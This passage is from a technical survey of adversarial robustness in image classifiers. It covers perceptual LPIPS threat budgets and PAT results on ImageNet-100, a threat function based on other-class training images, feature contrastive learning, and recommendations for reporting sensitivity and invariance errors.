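To check whether the distance matched human perception, Laidlaw and colleagues showed people pairs of images, one natural and one perturbed, for a second each, and asked whether they were the same or different. Across seven kinds of attack at three strengths, the share of "different" answers correlated with the AlexNet distance at 0.94. People were not asked what the images showed, but asking whether they looked different is right for a budget meant to include only invisible changes, since a change that nobody can see can't alter the label people give.

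It also explains why Addepalli and colleagues found the same AlexNet distance inadequate for separating visible changes that alter the label from visible changes that don't. For example, a strip of bright noise across a frog may be far more noticeable than the few strokes that make it look like a deer.

The table gives results on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. "All five" is the share of images on which the model resisted all five attacks: $\ell_\infty$, $\ell_2$, spatial warping, recolouring and distortion through JPEG compression. The last column shows results for an attack that searches directly within the LPIPS budget.

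| Training | Clean | All five | LPIPS attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| $\ell_\infty$ | 81.7% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| $\ell_2$ | 75.3% | 12.3% | 0.5% |
| PAT, using its own activations | 72.6% | 32.5% | 2.4% |

PAT used none of the five attacks in training, yet it was far more robust to the combination than the other models. This robustness came with lower clean accuracy. PAT was also less robust to $\ell_\infty$ perturbations than the model trained against them (45.0% against 55.7%), and the LPIPS attack still succeeded against it on nearly every image.

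A perceptual budget can include large harmless changes while leaving out harmful ones that are small in the $\ell_\infty$ sense. If the budget contains only invisible changes, a model can be robust to all of them without making an invariance-based error. But networks trained on MNIST with a budget of 0.2 were over-invariant well beyond that budget, and the same could happen with a perceptual budget. PAT has a further risk when it measures distance with the network being trained. If that network stops responding to a feature, changes to the feature no longer count towards the distance. The budget then grows to include those changes, and training gives the changed images their original label.

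The practical threat function of Muthukumar and colleagues avoids this because it relies on training images from other classes, not on a network. If $\tilde x$ stands for such an image, the threat of a perturbation δ to an image $x$ is

$$d(x,\delta)=\max_{\tilde x}\;\frac{\max(\langle\delta,u\rangle,\,0)}{\tfrac12\|\tilde x-x\|_2},\qquad u=\frac{\tilde x-x}{\|\tilde x-x\|_2}.$$

The numerator is how far δ moves the image towards $\tilde x$. A perturbation that goes halfway to an image of another class has a threat of 1, which is the usual limit, and moving away from every such image adds no threat. The allowed set is convex, with flat sides, so PGD and AutoAttack can use it with a different projection step. Projection, which finds the nearest allowed image, is much harder with a network-based distance.

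Muthukumar and colleagues prove that the true labelling is perfectly robust under the exact version of their function. The practical version uses half the distance to a training image, which can be too large. This version would lead to the shifted classifier in the two-number example, as would the adaptive radii of Chowdhury and Urner.

Their ImageNet test could not expose this problem because it left out the harder case, a perturbation that changes just enough of a picture to alter its label. The harmful changes in the test replaced the whole photograph with one from a different class, and the harmless ones were corruptions such as blur, noise and fog. They used the function to evaluate existing robust models and did not train new ones with it.

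### Rewarding sensitivity to useful features

All these methods limit how much of the input a model must ignore. In *Balancing Robustness and Sensitivity using Feature Contrastive Learning*, Kim, Glasner and colleagues (2021) also train the model to respond to the parts that matter. They define a pixel's utility as the rate at which the loss changes when that pixel changes, and its sensitivity as the rate at which the network's features change. The two can differ because only the loss depends on the correct label.

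1. Compute the utility of every pixel in a training image.
2. Add random noise to the $k$ pixels with the lowest utility, which gives features $z^+$.
3. Add random noise to the $k$ pixels with the highest utility, which gives features $z^-$.
4. Train the network to keep $z^+$ close to the original features $z$, and to move $z^-$ away from them.

Step 4 adds a contrastive loss to the usual cross-entropy loss. Balanced training for text has the same structure, but it uses synonyms instead of low-utility pixels and antonyms instead of high-utility ones.

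Kim and colleagues tested this on altered MNIST images in which a small digit in the corner matters only when the central digit is between 0 and 4. In that case, any corner digit moves the image into a new class. Each new class had only about 50 training examples, compared with 5,000 for each ordinary class, so a network could do well in training by ignoring the corners. The new method left the network's ability to use the corner digit about the same. On a test set with all 15 classes equally common, it scored 92.1%, compared with 92.5% for ordinary training. It also made the network much more resistant to noise. When random grey values replaced 15% of the pixels, the new method scored 63.8% and ordinary training 41.2%.

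The method also worked to some extent on film reviews. Accuracy in classifying sentences stayed at 87.5%, while the correlation between the model's sensitivity to a word and people's ratings of how strongly the word expresses a sentiment rose from 0.67 to 0.76. The ratings are a useful check because they were not used in training.

These tests use random noise and word removal. Kim and colleagues say they do not try to improve robustness to adversarial perturbations, and that a model sensitive to important features shouldn't be robust to changes in them. They compute utility from the model's own loss. If a network's output doesn't depend on a feature, changing that feature doesn't alter the loss, so its utility is zero. The feature would then fall into the low-utility group, and training would reinforce the network's insensitivity to it. They suggest taking utility from an external source,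 such as a better-trained model, which would help only if that model used the feature.

### What a fair test of both errors must report

A method can improve both clean and robust accuracy while its model misses more changes in the true label, so neither score can replace a direct test for these misses. Rauter and colleagues ask that papers on new defences also report robustness to invariance-based examples. That figure means little unless the paper reports several other things with it.

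Several people should label each altered image, with "no valid label" among the options, and the paper should report how often they agreed. The sensitivity score should include only images that keep their original label, and the invariance score only images with a clear new label. Sorting the images this way would also remove invalid images from the ordinary robust accuracy. The sorting must not depend on the tested model's answers, because those answers could then affect which images are used to test it.

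Both searches should be equally thorough, but researchers have developed adversarial attacks for more than a decade, while most label-changing images come from one automated method and a few hand edits. The search that Tausani and colleagues used to find invariances can also run in reverse, to look for adversarial examples by holding the image's representation fixed and changing an output unit as much as possible. People would still have to label the resulting images, and a model shouldn't train on images from the generator that supplies its test images. Rauter and colleagues kept the sources separate by training on automated examples and testing on hand-made ones.

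Evaluations should compare each robust model with the same architecture after ordinary training and report clean accuracy for both. A score near 50% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points with 100 images and about three with 1,000. Most differences between the methods in this section are smaller than ten points, so 100 images are often too few to tell the methods apart.

The two scores should stay separate, because ranking methods by a combined score requires knowing what share of adversarial examples are invariance-based, which few people deploying a model could know. Rauter and colleagues also combine the scores into a weighted average, using this share as the weight. By that measure, joint training is the best of their methods when the share is between 43% and 90%, adversarial training is best below that range, and ordinary training is best above it.

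Even when accuracy is reported separately for label-preserving and label-changing images, it can remain unclear how well a model tells the two kinds of change apart. Suppose each original image has one version of each kind, and a model is right on 70% of each kind. It could be right on both versions for anywhere from 40% to 70% of the originals. Reporting that percentage directly would remove the ambiguity. A model that never changes its answer would score zero on this measure, as would one that always changes it.
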